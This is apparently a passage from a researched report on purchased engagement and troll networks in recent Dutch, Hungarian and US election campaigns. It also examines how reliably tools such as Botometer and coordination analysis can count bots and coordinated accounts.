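The experiment measured how easily people can buy engagement and how well platforms police it, but not whether the purchases brought the posts to more real users. The posts were also non-political, and platforms might watch election topics more closely.

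In the first round, NATO StratCom COE estimated that over 90 per cent of purchased engagement served commercial purposes, but it also found engagement bought for 721 political pages and 52 government pages, including the official accounts of two presidents. In 2025, the accounts that delivered the likes the team bought also promoted several kinds of politics, as one would expect if sellers serve any customer. Some accounts on X reposted attacks on the Biden administration, while some on Bluesky followed critics of Trump.

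The sellers' income is modest. The Financial Intelligence Unit of Latvia examined the team's ten payments but could reliably trace only four, because the others passed through services that pool many customers' money. One seller, apparently based in Russia, received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months. Its income was high in 2024, a year with many elections, and fell sharply afterwards, but the payments do not show what its customers ordered.

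### The Dutch election of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October, journalists at the broadcaster RTL Nieuws noticed strange names among accounts that retweeted politicians, such as "Anock van Dinik". Anock is not a known Dutch first name. Trollrensics, a group that investigates troll networks, then wrote software to list everyone who had retweeted a given post, and found hundreds of similar accounts. HEIO's *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025* (2026), the final report of a consortium that monitored the campaign, counts 550 accounts of this type that reposted political content, out of thousands.

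The 550 accounts made over 23,000 posts, according to *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* (Voltsichina and van der Noordaa, 2026). Most were retweets of Dutch political messages. Forum voor Democratie, a far-right party, received the most retweets, followed by Geert Wilders and his party, PVV. The more moderate right-wing parties VVD and CDA received one retweet each during the whole campaign, according to DutchNews.nl's *Foreign "troll army" skewed election campaign towards far right* (2025).

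The total averages about 42 posts per account. *How an international troll network tried to meddle in the Dutch election*, published by SIDN, whose fund supported the research, describes accounts that often reposted hundreds of times a day. Such accounts must have been either a small minority of the 550 or among the tens of thousands that Trollrensics found later.

The accounts also followed small, anonymous users who posted divisive material. RTL found 204 users with more than 50 false followers each, and 161 of them had more false followers than real ones. This could make an obscure user appear to have a following, and perhaps rank higher in X's recommendations.

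X had recently begun to show where accounts were based, which helped the investigators more than the odd names did. At least 225 of the 550 accounts were in Nigeria. RTL traced just over half to African countries and placed others in the United States and Germany, although their operators may have disguised their location. HEIO overstates this when it writes that all 550 were in Nigeria, Ghana or Ivory Coast.

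X suspended some of the accounts in the weeks after RTL published its findings, but most were still active when Voltsichina and van der Noordaa checked. Platform representatives told Dutch MPs that they had detected few or no disinformation attempts before the election, according to DutchNews.nl's *Beware the trolls, institute tells government as elections near* (2026).

A different network of some 23,000 accounts from Vietnam spent about a month liking posts on the Facebook page of Frans Timmermans, leader of the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. HEIO traced them to a Vietnamese company that sells engagement, but did not name a buyer. The buyer was not necessarily Timmermans or his party, since anyone can order likes for anyone else. In September 2026, several independent Russian news outlets, including Meduza, gained thousands of suspicious Telegram subscribers in an apparent attack, according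 to Meduza's *Russian Telegram channels are suddenly gaining thousands of suspicious new followers* (2026).

### The same accounts in Hungary

In late March 2026, shortly before Hungary's April parliamentary election, Trollrensics noticed accounts from the Dutch network following Hungarian users who supported Prime Minister Viktor Orbán or Russia. The clearest link is a set of accounts that all used the name Laurine Hayven. Investigators had found dozens of them during the Dutch campaign, and several now followed Hungarian profiles. Operators can easily reuse false accounts in another country's election because they only have to change the name, picture and biography.

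This time the accounts mostly followed people and retweeted much less. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa examined 21 Hungarian users whom the network followed. Of these users' roughly 22,000 different followers, 1,770, or about 8 per cent, had suspicious locations in Africa and Asia, including 1,040 in Nigeria.

The evidence for reuse is fairly good, but weaker for the size of the Hungarian operation. The investigators chose the 21 users because network accounts followed them, so all 21 would be expected to have followers in Nigeria. They did not compare them with other small political accounts, such as ones opposed to Orbán, which may also attract followers from abroad. They also suggest that many apparently American Trump supporters belonged to the Nigerian network. One Hungarian account, huxit2026, had 3,207 such followers and only 744 who were identifiably Hungarian. However, a profile's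 style cannot show who runs it, and real Trump supporters may follow Orbán's allies.

### Automation and the missing paymaster

Some accounts showed clear signs of bulk production. Of 79 followers located in Hong Kong, 20 had the same biography, including a Chinese full stop at the end of an English sentence. They had posted nothing, yet each followed between 1,400 and 3,900 users. Many of the accounts in Vietnam had an English name followed by a string of digits. In the Dutch campaign, accounts posted dozens of retweets within minutes.

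Other details suggest that people were involved. Someone changed names and profile pictures during the investigation. Dozens of the Nigerian accounts posed as Elon Musk, and others as members of his family or ageing rock musicians, which would be an odd choice for a Hungarian campaign. Fraudsters often impersonate celebrities and follow thousands of strangers, so some of these accounts may have had nothing to do with the election. Nobody has published the software or interviewed an operator, so the share of automated activity is unknown.

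No one has identified who paid for the network. Jelle Postma of Justice for Prosperity, a member of the HEIO consortium, pointed to Russia, which he said runs such operations from West Africa. Earlier press investigations had linked troll farms in Ghana and Nigeria to Russian money. The choice of parties is consistent with Russian involvement, but also with other explanations, such as a domestic supporter buying retweets from a West African seller. HEIO could not attribute the network to a state. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD said it had no indications of a large-scale, state-backed campaign against the Netherlands, which would not rule out a small campaign or a private client.

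Pieter van Boheemen, who coordinated the research, argued that the network was too large, well coordinated and expensive to be the work of a few unconnected individuals. Ready-made X accounts cost about a cent each in 2025, which weakens the point about expense, at least for the 550 accounts first identified. Running them for months would still take time or money.

Lidewij de Vos, leader of Forum voor Democratie, the party that gained most, said that 500 accounts could not have decided an election in which half a million people voted for her party. In answers to parliament, published in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), the interior minister also called the impact limited because the accounts were few. He declined to say whether Russia was involved. However, the number of accounts is a poor measure of their effect, because amplification is meant to work through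 the real users who see the posts. A small network could reach many people, although nobody has shown that this one did.

### Inflated views before the US midterms

On 11 and 12 September 2026, at least eight posts on X carried fabricated videos of well-known American actors. Each clip had CNN's logo and a message not to vote for Democrats in the midterm elections on 3 November. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 such videos supplied by Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks pro-Russian bots. The group attributed them to Matryoshka, a Russian operation that it named after the nesting dolls because its accounts hide behind one another. The Insider did not publish the links, to avoid spreading the videos, so readers cannot check the attribution.

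In October, Bloomberg reported that the operators were using bots to raise view counts, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of press coverage, Antibot4Navalny saw posts jump to 200,000 views in the first hour and then stop growing, and Mother Jones estimated that one post had probably reached only a few thousand real users. At the 2025 price, 200,000 views on X would have cost about €13.

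A view count is often the only sign of reach that outsiders can see, so inflating it does more damage than adding a few hundred false likes. Reporters may use the count to decide whether a fabricated video deserves an article, and the article can then give the video the audience it lacked. Researchers who rank operations by views will put those with the most bots at the top. Operators may also mislead their clients by presenting the total as proof of success.

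According to HEIO, at least 40 accounts copied a statement by Wilders about Islamic schools in July 2025, and the posts reached about nine million views on X. HEIO attributes the spread to a network made up largely of bots. If that is right, some of those views may have come from bots.

Investigators can look for views that arrive suddenly and bring few likes or replies, but neither sign is conclusive. The advertisements in the NATO centre's experiment drew one like per thousand views, although the platforms had shown them to users in the ordinary way, and a post can also gain views suddenly when a famous account shares it. It is more informative that the Matryoshka videos' view counts stayed flat after the first hour. If the false views had led X's ranking software to promote the videos widely, real users should have kept adding views.

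## Telling automated accounts from people

RTL's journalists spotted the Dutch network because some of its accounts had odd first names. Researchers can't check millions of profiles by hand, so to measure how much of an election debate is automated, they need a test that software can apply to every account. Some use activity rules, which label an account a bot if it posts more than a fixed number of times a day. Others use classifiers, programs that learn from accounts already labelled as bots or people and then score new ones. These two methods produced many of the percentages that newspapers quoted after the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election.

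### Fifty tweets a day

Howard and Kollanyi (2016), in *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit*, studied about 1.5 million tweets on Britain's EU referendum, posted by 313,832 accounts between 5 and 12 June 2016. They classed an account as using "heavy automation" if it had posted at least 50 of these tweets a day, or 350 over the collection period. Such accounts sent 179,083 tweets, 14 per cent of those sorted by hashtag. As each account had sent at least 350, there cannot have been many more than 500 of them. These accounts sent 15.1 per cent of the tweets that used only Remain hashtags and 14.7 per cent of those that used only Leave hashtags.

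Anyone with the tweets can repeat this count, but it measures how much an account posts, not whether software does the posting. Howard and Kollanyi acknowledged that very heavy human users might reach 50 tweets a day, especially by retweeting, and that some bots post rarely. They examined the ten busiest accounts and judged seven of them almost certainly bots. Accounts openly declared as bots sent only 1,531 tweets, about 0.1 per cent of the total.

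Kreil (2019) tested the rule that flags accounts averaging at least 50 tweets a day on 306,954 accounts whose owners' identity Twitter had verified. Over nine days in November 2018, it flagged 4,475 of them (1.46 per cent), which sent 30.7 per cent of the tweets in the sample. When Howard's team had applied the rule to the US election, it had flagged only 0.11 per cent of accounts and 17.9 per cent of tweets. Kreil concluded that the method must be flawed, since verified users should not include a higher share of bots than the accounts in an election debate.

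The comparison is not quite fair, because Howard's team counted only tweets with election hashtags, while Kreil counted everything an account posted, which makes 50 a day much easier to reach. Verified accounts can also be automated, and a newspaper may well post its headlines that way. Still, there was no proof that the users in the sample were bots, and some people do post this often. The author Cory Doctorow averaged 142 tweets a day, and Johannes Kahrs, a member of the German parliament, sent up to 300.

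Rules about other features have similar problems. One economist treated usernames with exactly eight digits as a sign of a bot and announced that the Scottish politician Nicola Sturgeon had 73,000 fake followers, but Twitter itself suggested such names to new users. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) found that 8.8 per cent of accounts in a large sample of public tweets had a name followed by a long string of digits. Ferrara (2023) notes in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* that operators can also adapt once they know a rule. For example, a bot can post 49 times a day to stay under a threshold of 50.

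### How Botometer works

Botometer, the best-known classifier, gives a Twitter account a bot score based on how closely the account resembles known bots. Researchers at Indiana University launched it in 2014 as BotOrNot. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped build it, explain how it works in *Social Bots*.

Botometer's developers trained the first version on a single existing collection of labelled accounts, in which the "bots" were accounts lured by decoy profiles and the "humans" were verified users. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that the people who collected the "bot" accounts called them "content polluters" and did not claim that software ran them. Later versions added hand-labelled accounts, purchased fake followers, celebrity accounts and self-declared bots. By 2019 the collection held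 57,155 accounts labelled "bot" and 30,853 labelled "human".

For each account, the software downloads recent tweets and mentions and turns them into more than 1,000 numbers, known as features. These include the account's age, how many users it follows per follower, how regular the gaps between its tweets are, how varied its vocabulary is and how emotional its language is.

The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the account follows more than ten users for each follower, and then labels the account "bot" or "human". The trees differ because each is built from a different random part of the training data. In the early versions, the bot score was the share of trees that labelled the account "bot", so 70 trees out of 100 gave a score of 0.7.

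Many users read 0.7 as a 70 per cent chance that the account was a bot, which it is not. In version 3, the developers first rescaled the scores so that they behaved like probabilities for a population resembling the training data, where about half the accounts or more are bots. They then added a second figure, the complete automation probability, for a population in which 15 per cent of accounts are bots. It uses Bayes' theorem, where S is the score:

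P(bot | S) = 0.15 × P(S | bot) / [0.15 × P(S | bot) + 0.85 × P(S | human)]

Suppose a score is five times as common among bots as among people. The formula assumes that 15 per cent of accounts are bots, so it gives an account with this score a 47 per cent chance of being a bot. If bots make up only 2 per cent of the accounts in a debate, the correct figure is 9 per cent. A user therefore has to know roughly how common bots are before the score is much use for judging a single account. The 15 per cent figure was itself an estimate from an earlier version of Botometer, and Gallwitz and Kreil note that nobody had checked those results by hand.

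Version 4 replaced the single forest with several, one trained to recognise people and one for each kind of bot, such as spammers or fake followers. The final score comes from whichever forest gives the clearest result. The developers made this change because a forest trained on one kind of bot often fails on another. Yang and colleagues show that some forests trained on one collection of accounts did worse than guessing when tested on others.

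To count bots, researchers who use Botometer usually choose a threshold and label every account that scores above it a bot. Many choose 0.5. Pew Research Center used 0.43, which gave the most accurate results on 206 hand-labelled accounts. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of users who share false news, lists thresholds from 0.25 to 0.76, though the lowest applies to the automation probability, which is on a different scale from the others. Yang and colleagues advise against arbitrary thresholds. They recommend comparing the whole distribution of scores between two groups of accounts or, if a study needs a yes-or-no label, repeating the analysis with several thresholds.

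### What it found in two elections

The most quoted result is Bessi and Ferrara's estimate for the 2016 US election, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, cite as a leading example of work that relies on Botometer. Bessi and Ferrara collected 20.7 million tweets about the election from nearly 2.8 million users between 16 September and 21 October 2016. Because Twitter limited data requests, they tested only the 50,000 most active users, with a threshold of 0.5. Botometer flagged 7,183 of them, or 14.4 per cent. Bessi and Ferrara applied this rate to all the users and estimated that about 400,000 bots had posted 3.8 million tweets, nearly a fifth of the total.

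That extension assumes that someone who tweeted once about a debate was as likely to be a bot as one of the 50,000 busiest users. But Bessi and Ferrara listed incessant posting as a mark of bots. If they were right, bots were more common among the busiest users, and 400,000 is too high. The count also depends on the threshold. Bessi and Ferrara pointed out that raising it would have changed the count little, because most of the scores lay between 0.2 and 0.5. But lowering it slightly could have added thousands of accounts.

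*Social bots in election campaigns* (Keller and Klinger, 2019) examined the Twitter followers of seven German parties before and during the 2017 federal campaign. Using an unusually strict threshold of 0.76 to classify accounts as bots, the study reported that their share rose within a few months from 7.1 per cent of 638,674 followers (about 45,000) to 9.9 per cent of 838,026 (about 83,000).

In *Social Bots in a 2017 German state election*, Brachten et al. (2017) identified only 61 social bots, with no sign of a shared political strategy and little or no influence. They thought this might be because the election was regional and the debate was in German. The 61 accounts took part in a debate, whereas the 83,000 followed a party, so the counts are not comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to question whether the two teams were finding the same thing.

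### The base-rate problem

A bot detector can classify most accounts correctly and still greatly overestimate the number of bots. When the base rate (the true share of bots among the accounts tested) is low, even a small error rate among the many real people can produce more false alarms than there are bots.

Suppose that 10,000 accounts discuss an election and 200 of them are bots, a base rate of 2 per cent. Suppose also that a tool catches 90 per cent of the bots and flags 10 per cent of the people as bots.

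| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| People | 9,800 | 980 | 8,820 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,160 | 8,840 |

If 200 of the 10,000 accounts in a debate are bots, a tool that detects 90 per cent of bots and wrongly flags 10 per cent of people will flag 1,160 accounts. Only 180 of these, or 15.5 per cent, are bots. A researcher who counts every flagged account as a bot would report that 11.6 per cent of the accounts are automated, nearly six times the true figure of 2 per cent. The same tool would flag 10 per cent of accounts even if there were no bots.

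The problem does not show up in tests on equal numbers of bots and people. If 5,000 of the 10,000 accounts were bots, the tool would correctly flag 4,500 of them and wrongly flag 500 people. The total would be exactly right, at 5,000, because the false alarms would equal the missed bots. Developers often test classifiers on roughly balanced data like this, so high accuracy there is weak evidence of how well a classifier would work in a debate where bots are rare.

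A researcher who knows the tool's error rates can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the example, this gives (11.6 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 1.6 / 80, which is the true 2 per cent. The correction is accurate only if the error rates are known very precisely. The table shows what the researcher would conclude from the same 11.6 per cent with slightly different estimates of the tool's error rates.

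| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed detection rate | Corrected share of bots |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 7.8% |
| 8% | 90% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 2.0% |
| 11% | 90% | 0.8% |
| 12% | 90% | below zero |
| 10% | 70% | 2.7% |

The estimated share of bots barely changes if the detection rate is wrong by 20 percentage points, but an error of two points in the false positive rate more than doubles the estimate or makes it impossible, depending on the direction of the error. To measure the false positive rate, a researcher might run the tool on 500 accounts known to belong to people and find that it flags 50, or 10 per cent. Chance alone would leave a margin of about 2.6 points either way, so the true share of bots in the debate could be anything from zero to about 5 per cent. The 500 people would also have to resemble the people in the debate, which is harder to arrange than a large sample.

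### Testing the tool on known accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts, including those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, accounts whose owners openly described them as bots, and accounts from Botometer's own training data. They recorded each account's score daily from March to June 2019.

They then resampled the accounts so that 15 per cent were bots, the share the developers had assumed for Twitter as a whole. At the threshold of 0.76 used in the German study, 59 per cent of the accounts the tool flagged were bots, and it missed about 80 per cent of the bots. When the human accounts were all German politicians, only 24 per cent of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 90 per cent. These were easy cases, since any human reader could have told the politicians from the self-declared bots.

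The German figures imply that Botometer flagged about 10 per cent of bots and 5.6 per cent of politicians. Correcting for those rates raises Keller and Klinger's estimates of the share of bots among German parties' followers from 7.1 to 34 per cent and from 9.9 to 98 per cent. The last figure is implausible. Politicians are not typical followers, and the correction divides by the difference between the two rates, which is so small that a slight error in either changes the result greatly. A count like this therefore cannot give even a rough estimate of the true share.

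Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27 per cent of the self-declared bots and 7 per cent of the German politicians had scores on both sides of the 0.76 threshold. A study that collected its scores in a single week might have got a different result a week later.

Botometer's developers answered that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians the tool had flagged and found one partly automated account, that of a woman whose Facebook posts went out automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. The developers later added these politicians and bots to the training data for version 4. That probably improved the tool, but version 4's success on the same accounts would not show how it performs on unfamiliar ones.

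The same thing may explain why Botometer's ratings of members of the US Congress changed so much within about a year. When Gallwitz and Kreil tested the members' accounts in April 2018, Botometer rated 47 per cent of them as bots at the usual threshold of 0.5. In May 2019 it rated only 0.4 per cent as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added members of Congress to the training data as examples of people. In their other tests in May 2019, the tool flagged 12 per cent of Nobel laureates and 36 per cent of staff at the German news agency dpa as bots. It also rated 61 per cent of the bots in one public directory as human.

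### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

Checking a particular study requires looking at the accounts it counted as bots, because tests on Nobel laureates do not show what happened in that study. Most research teams do not publish these accounts. The critics Gallwitz and Kreil asked Keller and Klinger for examples. According to the critics' article *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* in Tagesspiegel Background, Keller sent four hand-picked accounts, all of which belonged to German businesses and had nothing to do with politics.

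Gallwitz and Kreil therefore repeated the study in May 2019. They scored 521,991 accounts that followed the same seven parties and had tweeted at least once. With the threshold of 0.76, Botometer labelled 270,572 of them, or 51.8 per cent, as bots, compared with 9.9 per cent in 2017. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the figure would have been 67 per cent. They then sorted the flagged accounts by score and inspected every 2,500th, 109 in total. For each one, they read its tweets and its exchanges with other users, looked for unusual timing, and checked which apps had sent the tweets.

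None of the 109 accounts was a social bot, defined here as a malicious automated account that passes for a person. More than a fifth had tweeted exactly once. One of these belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never received a reply. Many others had been inactive for months or years. Botometer gave any new account with a single tweet a score close to the maximum, whereas a rule based on high activity would not have flagged it. Six people had apparently received their scores because they let a mobile game post for them, and a local branch of the conservative CDU because it sent out its Facebook and Instagram posts through Twitter.

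The pair concluded that the best estimate of the number of social bots among the parties' followers was zero, but their sample was too small to establish that. Even if unflagged accounts were no more likely to be bots than flagged ones, as they reasonably assumed, finding none in 109 is compatible with a true share of up to about 2.7 per cent. Their repeat also came 20 months after the election, when the parties had fewer followers, perhaps partly because Twitter had removed some bots. An inspector can also mistake a well-disguised bot for a person. These limitations don't make the 9.9 per cent figure reliable, because Keller and Klinger's method would have counted single-tweet and dormant accounts as bots in 2017 too, if Botometer was already scoring them that way.

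The rise from 7.1 to 9.9 per cent in accounts flagged as bots would indicate a real rise in bots if Botometer's error rates had stayed the same, but they may not have. A campaign attracts new followers, and some of them will have opened an account for the occasion and posted once. Botometer would probably have flagged many of these people as bots, so the share could have risen even if no new bots had appeared.

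Adam Dunn and colleagues were the only researchers to give the critics their full list of bots, which had 197,971 of the roughly 5.1 million accounts that tweeted about vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of them, of which 11 no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, they found that 116 were people and organisations with no trace of automation, including paediatricians, a RAND economist and Wisconsin's leading farming newspaper. The other five used some automation, but not to attack vaccines. Two research groups uninvolved in the dispute reached similar results on pandemic debates. In one sample of 500 accounts, Botometer flagged 29 and a manual check found no bots. In another sample, it flagged 68 accounts, of which one was automated.

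Gallwitz and Kreil also object in principle to the usual study design, because moving the threshold can change the share of accounts classified as bots to almost anything between none and all, as with their 51.8 and 67 per cent. For an ideal classifier, moving the threshold has the same effect as changing the assumed base rate. A researcher who picks a threshold has therefore already assumed something about how common bots are, and cannot present the resulting share as a measurement.

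### The reply

One of Cresci and colleagues' arguments in defense of bot research is that accounts of public figures, which professional teams often manage, are a poor guide to how a detector performs on ordinary users. This is a fair objection to the tests on members of Congress and Nobel laureates, but it does not apply to the 109 German accounts or the 121 vaccine accounts, which the critics drew from lists of accounts that Botometer had flagged.

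They are right that the critics labelled some partly automated accounts in those samples as human. They also say the critics ignored suspended accounts in one analysis and treated them as human in another. In the German sample, counting the game players and the users who cross-posted from other platforms as bots would make about eight of the 109 flagged accounts bots. In the vaccine sample, counting the five partly automated accounts and all 11 deleted ones would make 16 of the 132 bots, or 12 per cent. Even under the most generous labelling, about nine in ten of the flagged accounts belonged to people who used no automation.

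Cresci and colleagues object more convincingly that the critics condemned a whole field after examining one tool, Botometer. It is a supervised classifier, meaning that it learns from labelled examples, and it judges accounts one at a time. Specialists had warned since 2013 that such classifiers miss sophisticated bots. The critics did not test any detectors that look for groups of accounts acting alike. The 25,860 fraudulent accounts in the Russian election debate of 2011 are also a strong counterexample to Gallwitz and Kreil's suggestion that social bots are a myth without a single credible example. The researchers who found those accounts relied on registration data, not on a bot score.

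The reply also lists successes. Platforms have removed accounts that bot studies had identified, and some research findings later matched removals that the companies had made independently. In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned investors about bots after academics had described them. These cases show that detection can find some harmful accounts, but not that it can count them. If a tool flags 1,000 accounts and only 100 are bots, an investigator can still find those bots by checking each account, but publishing the total would be misleading.

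The critics are therefore right that percentages based on unchecked Botometer scores, including the German 9.9 per cent and Bessi and Ferrara's fifth of the 2016 conversation, are not evidence of how many bots took part. The true figures could be lower or, since the tool also misses bots, higher. But the critics have not shown that there were no bots, or that a high score is no reason to look more closely. Elmas studied over a million checks that members of the public ran on Botometer between 2020 and 2023, and found that accounts many people had independently suspected received higher scores, and that Twitter was more likely to suspend them. The scores therefore carry some information, although the same study found that people often objected to them. Of 5,710 users who told Botometer what they thought an account was, 62 per cent answered "human", often explaining that the account was their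 own.

Both sides recommend similar remedies. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser want researchers to check every flagged account by hand, or a random sample if there are too many. Cresci and colleagues recommend using several independent labellers who work from a published definition, and releasing the labels and scores. Gallwitz and Kreil would ignore any claim about bots that comes without a list of accounts. Some researchers also compare detectors, as in *Insights into elections*, a study of the 2018 US midterms that used Botometer, DeBot and Bot-hunter. Agreement among three tools gives more reason to suspect an account, unless they were trained on the same mislabelled examples.

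### After Twitter closed free access

Botometer needed Twitter's data to score an account, and Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. According to Elmas, people were still running about 520 checks a day that June, but none by early July.

The tool returned in 2024 as Botometer X, which is largely an archive of scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to the *Botometer X Python API* documentation from Indiana's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). It has no archived score for accounts opened later, and an old score may be useless if the account has since changed hands, as many in the Dutch network apparently had. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* says that users can also calculate new scores, but only from data they supply themselves. Two related tools for spotting bot amplification, BotAmp and BotSlayer, are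 unavailable, according to OSoMe's *Archived Projects*.

BotometerLite, a faster version of Botometer, is better suited to old data because it uses only the profile information that Twitter attached to every tweet. Researchers who saved tweets from a past election can therefore score the accounts as they were at the time. It is somewhat less accurate than the full version and has the same base-rate problem.

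Researchers still use these scores. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories on X, identified bots with Botometer X and called the tool a "well-validated foundation". The French study of false news was more careful. Its researchers checked each of the 272 accounts that scored above 0.4 and kept them all in the sample, because Botometer is known to flag real people.

For elections since 2023, outsiders have few reliable general-purpose detectors. Anyone who can collect the posts can still apply an activity rule, with the same faults as before. Many classifiers exist, but *Social Media Bot Detection Research* points out that nobody can reliably check their performance on X without current data, and software that writes like a person makes older training sets even less useful. The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges large platforms to give researchers data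 access on reasonable request, and TikTok, Meta and Google have opened programmes. Cresci and colleagues describe these as far more limited than the old access, with opaque and strict application procedures. Bluesky and Mastodon are more open, but fewer voters use them, and researchers there have hardly any accounts reliably labelled as bots or people.

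## Finding accounts that act together

A bot classifier does not flag a paid troll who types her own posts, and a person who opens her profile may find nothing odd. She is much easier to catch if thirty other accounts post the same sentences in the same minute. Researchers have therefore moved from judging accounts one at a time to comparing them with each other. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, argue that social bots make up only a small part of recent astroturfing campaigns, but that every campaign needs several accounts to push its message.

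### How the method works

Researchers first choose a trace, meaning a public action that two accounts might share, such as posting the same text, linking to the same page or reposting the same message. They connect any two accounts that left the same trace within a short time window, and weight each connection, for example by how often the pair did so. They then discard the connections that could easily arise by chance. The accounts that are still connected form clusters.

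Suppose 10,000 accounts discuss a mayoral election, and five of them repost some of the same messages on one day.

| Message (number of accounts that reposted it) | Ada | Bo | Cy | Dee | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's announcement (5,000) | 09:00:05 | 09:00:20 | 09:00:40 | 09:00:30 | 14:10:00 |
| Attack on her rival's tax record (5) | 10:15:02 | 10:15:08 | 10:15:31 | – | 16:40:00 |
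| Rumour about a bridge (5) | 11:30:10 | 11:30:15 | 11:30:50 | – | – |
| Cartoon of the rival (5) | 13:05:01 | 13:05:44 | 13:05:20 | – | 19:00:00 |

With a one-minute window, each pair among Ada, Bo and Cy shares four reposts. Dee shares one repost with each of them, but that was the announcement, which half the accounts reposted. Eli shares none, because he reposted everything hours later. If the researcher requires at least three shared reposts, the cluster is Ada, Bo and Cy.

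Some studies weight messages by rarity instead of counting them. If N accounts take part in the debate and n of them reposted a message, its weight is w = ln(N / n). The announcement gets a weight of 0.69 and each of the other messages 7.6. The similarity of two accounts is then

(sum of w² over the messages both reposted) / (√(sum of w² over the first account's messages) × √(sum of w² over the second's)).

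This gives 1 for Ada and Bo and 0.05 for Ada and Dee. For Ada and Eli it gives 0.82, because the formula ignores time. Eli may just be a keen supporter who reads the same local accounts after work, so whether he looks suspicious depends largely on the time window chosen.

### The campaigns in Twitter's archive

From October 2018, Twitter published the posts of accounts it had removed for taking part in hidden campaigns. Schoch and colleagues combined everything released up to February 2021 with the South Korean intelligence service's accounts from 2012. This gave them 46 campaigns, and they focused on the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets.

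One method links two accounts if both posted the same text within one minute (co-tweeting). It also links accounts that retweeted the same message within one minute of each other (co-retweeting), but only if the pair did so at least ten times. Any account with at least one link counts as detected. On average, the method detected 74 per cent of a campaign's accounts.

To see how often the rule would flag ordinary users, the team compared them with campaign accounts in six cases: the Internet Research Agency's work in the United States, Germany and Russia, a Chinese campaign about the Hong Kong protests, a Venezuelan campaign and the South Korean one. For each case they drew a random sample of users in the target country and a second sample of users there who had used the campaign's hashtags on the same days. They matched both samples to the campaign's accounts by how much they tweeted. In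 the American case, the rule flagged more than 80 per cent of the agency's accounts and about 1 per cent of the ordinary ones. False positives became common only when the window was much longer than a minute.

The base-rate problem applies here too. If 100 of 10,000 accounts belonged to a campaign, the rule would flag about 80 campaign accounts and 99 ordinary users. The real error rate is probably higher than 1 per cent, because the rule flags an account that acts in step with any other account in the data. The data included all the campaign's accounts, but the comparison groups were random samples, which would seldom have included both an activist and the friends she posts with.

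Twitter might also have found these campaigns by looking for copied posts, in which case the 74 per cent would partly measure Twitter's own method. Schoch and colleagues doubt this, because Twitter released the accounts of one Iranian campaign in batches months apart, even though accounts in different batches had co-tweeted. The South Korean names avoid this problem because they came from the intelligence officers' own computers. But the team had developed the method on those accounts, so they are a poor test of whether it works elsewhere.

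### Why paid workers leave these patterns

Schoch and colleagues explain the copying with the principal-agent theory they applied to the South Korean officers. When workers don't care about the cause and managers cannot easily check their personas, the workers reuse texts and post from several accounts at once with desktop software. Genuine activists, who need no pay or orders, tend to pick up messages from friends over hours or days and reword them.

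The theory also predicts that campaign accounts will be busiest when the workers are supervised. Campaign accounts tweeted mostly in office hours, whereas ordinary users were more active in the evening. The campaign accounts were less active at weekends, or on Fridays for campaigns linked to Muslim-majority countries such as Iran. In the American campaign, the trolls who posed as Black Lives Matter activists and those who posed as Trump supporters formed one connected network, as expected if they worked for the same employer.

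The share of accounts detected varied between campaigns, with no clear geographical pattern. Schoch and colleagues infer that some campaigns managed their workers better than others, but they had no evidence about how most campaigns were managed. A well-run campaign could avoid detection by paying for original posts and spacing them out over time.

Platforms have also made the one-minute window less useful. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* (Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson, 2023) reports that Facebook and Twitter routinely removed networks whose accounts shared links within a minute of each other. The researchers widened the window to 100 minutes and trained classifiers on the links that accounts shared and the types of website they linked to. The data had 10,737 accounts from Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations and 9,793 others. They measured performance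 with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation with the share of operation accounts that the classifier flags, and is 100 per cent when there are no errors. One of the better classifiers scored about 90 per cent on operations from a country it had not seen in training, and 91 per cent when it had trained on an earlier campaign from the same country. Both figures would be lower in a real debate, where operation accounts make up a smaller share of the total than the roughly half in this data.

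Not every campaign has adapted. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found groups of accounts that still relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting.

### The British election of 2019

Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, applied a version of the method to a whole national debate without knowing in advance whether it contained a hidden campaign. They collected 11,264,820 tweets by 1,179,659 users from the month before polling day on 12 December, then kept only the 1 per cent of users who had retweeted most. These 10,782 accounts had sent 39 per cent of the tweets.

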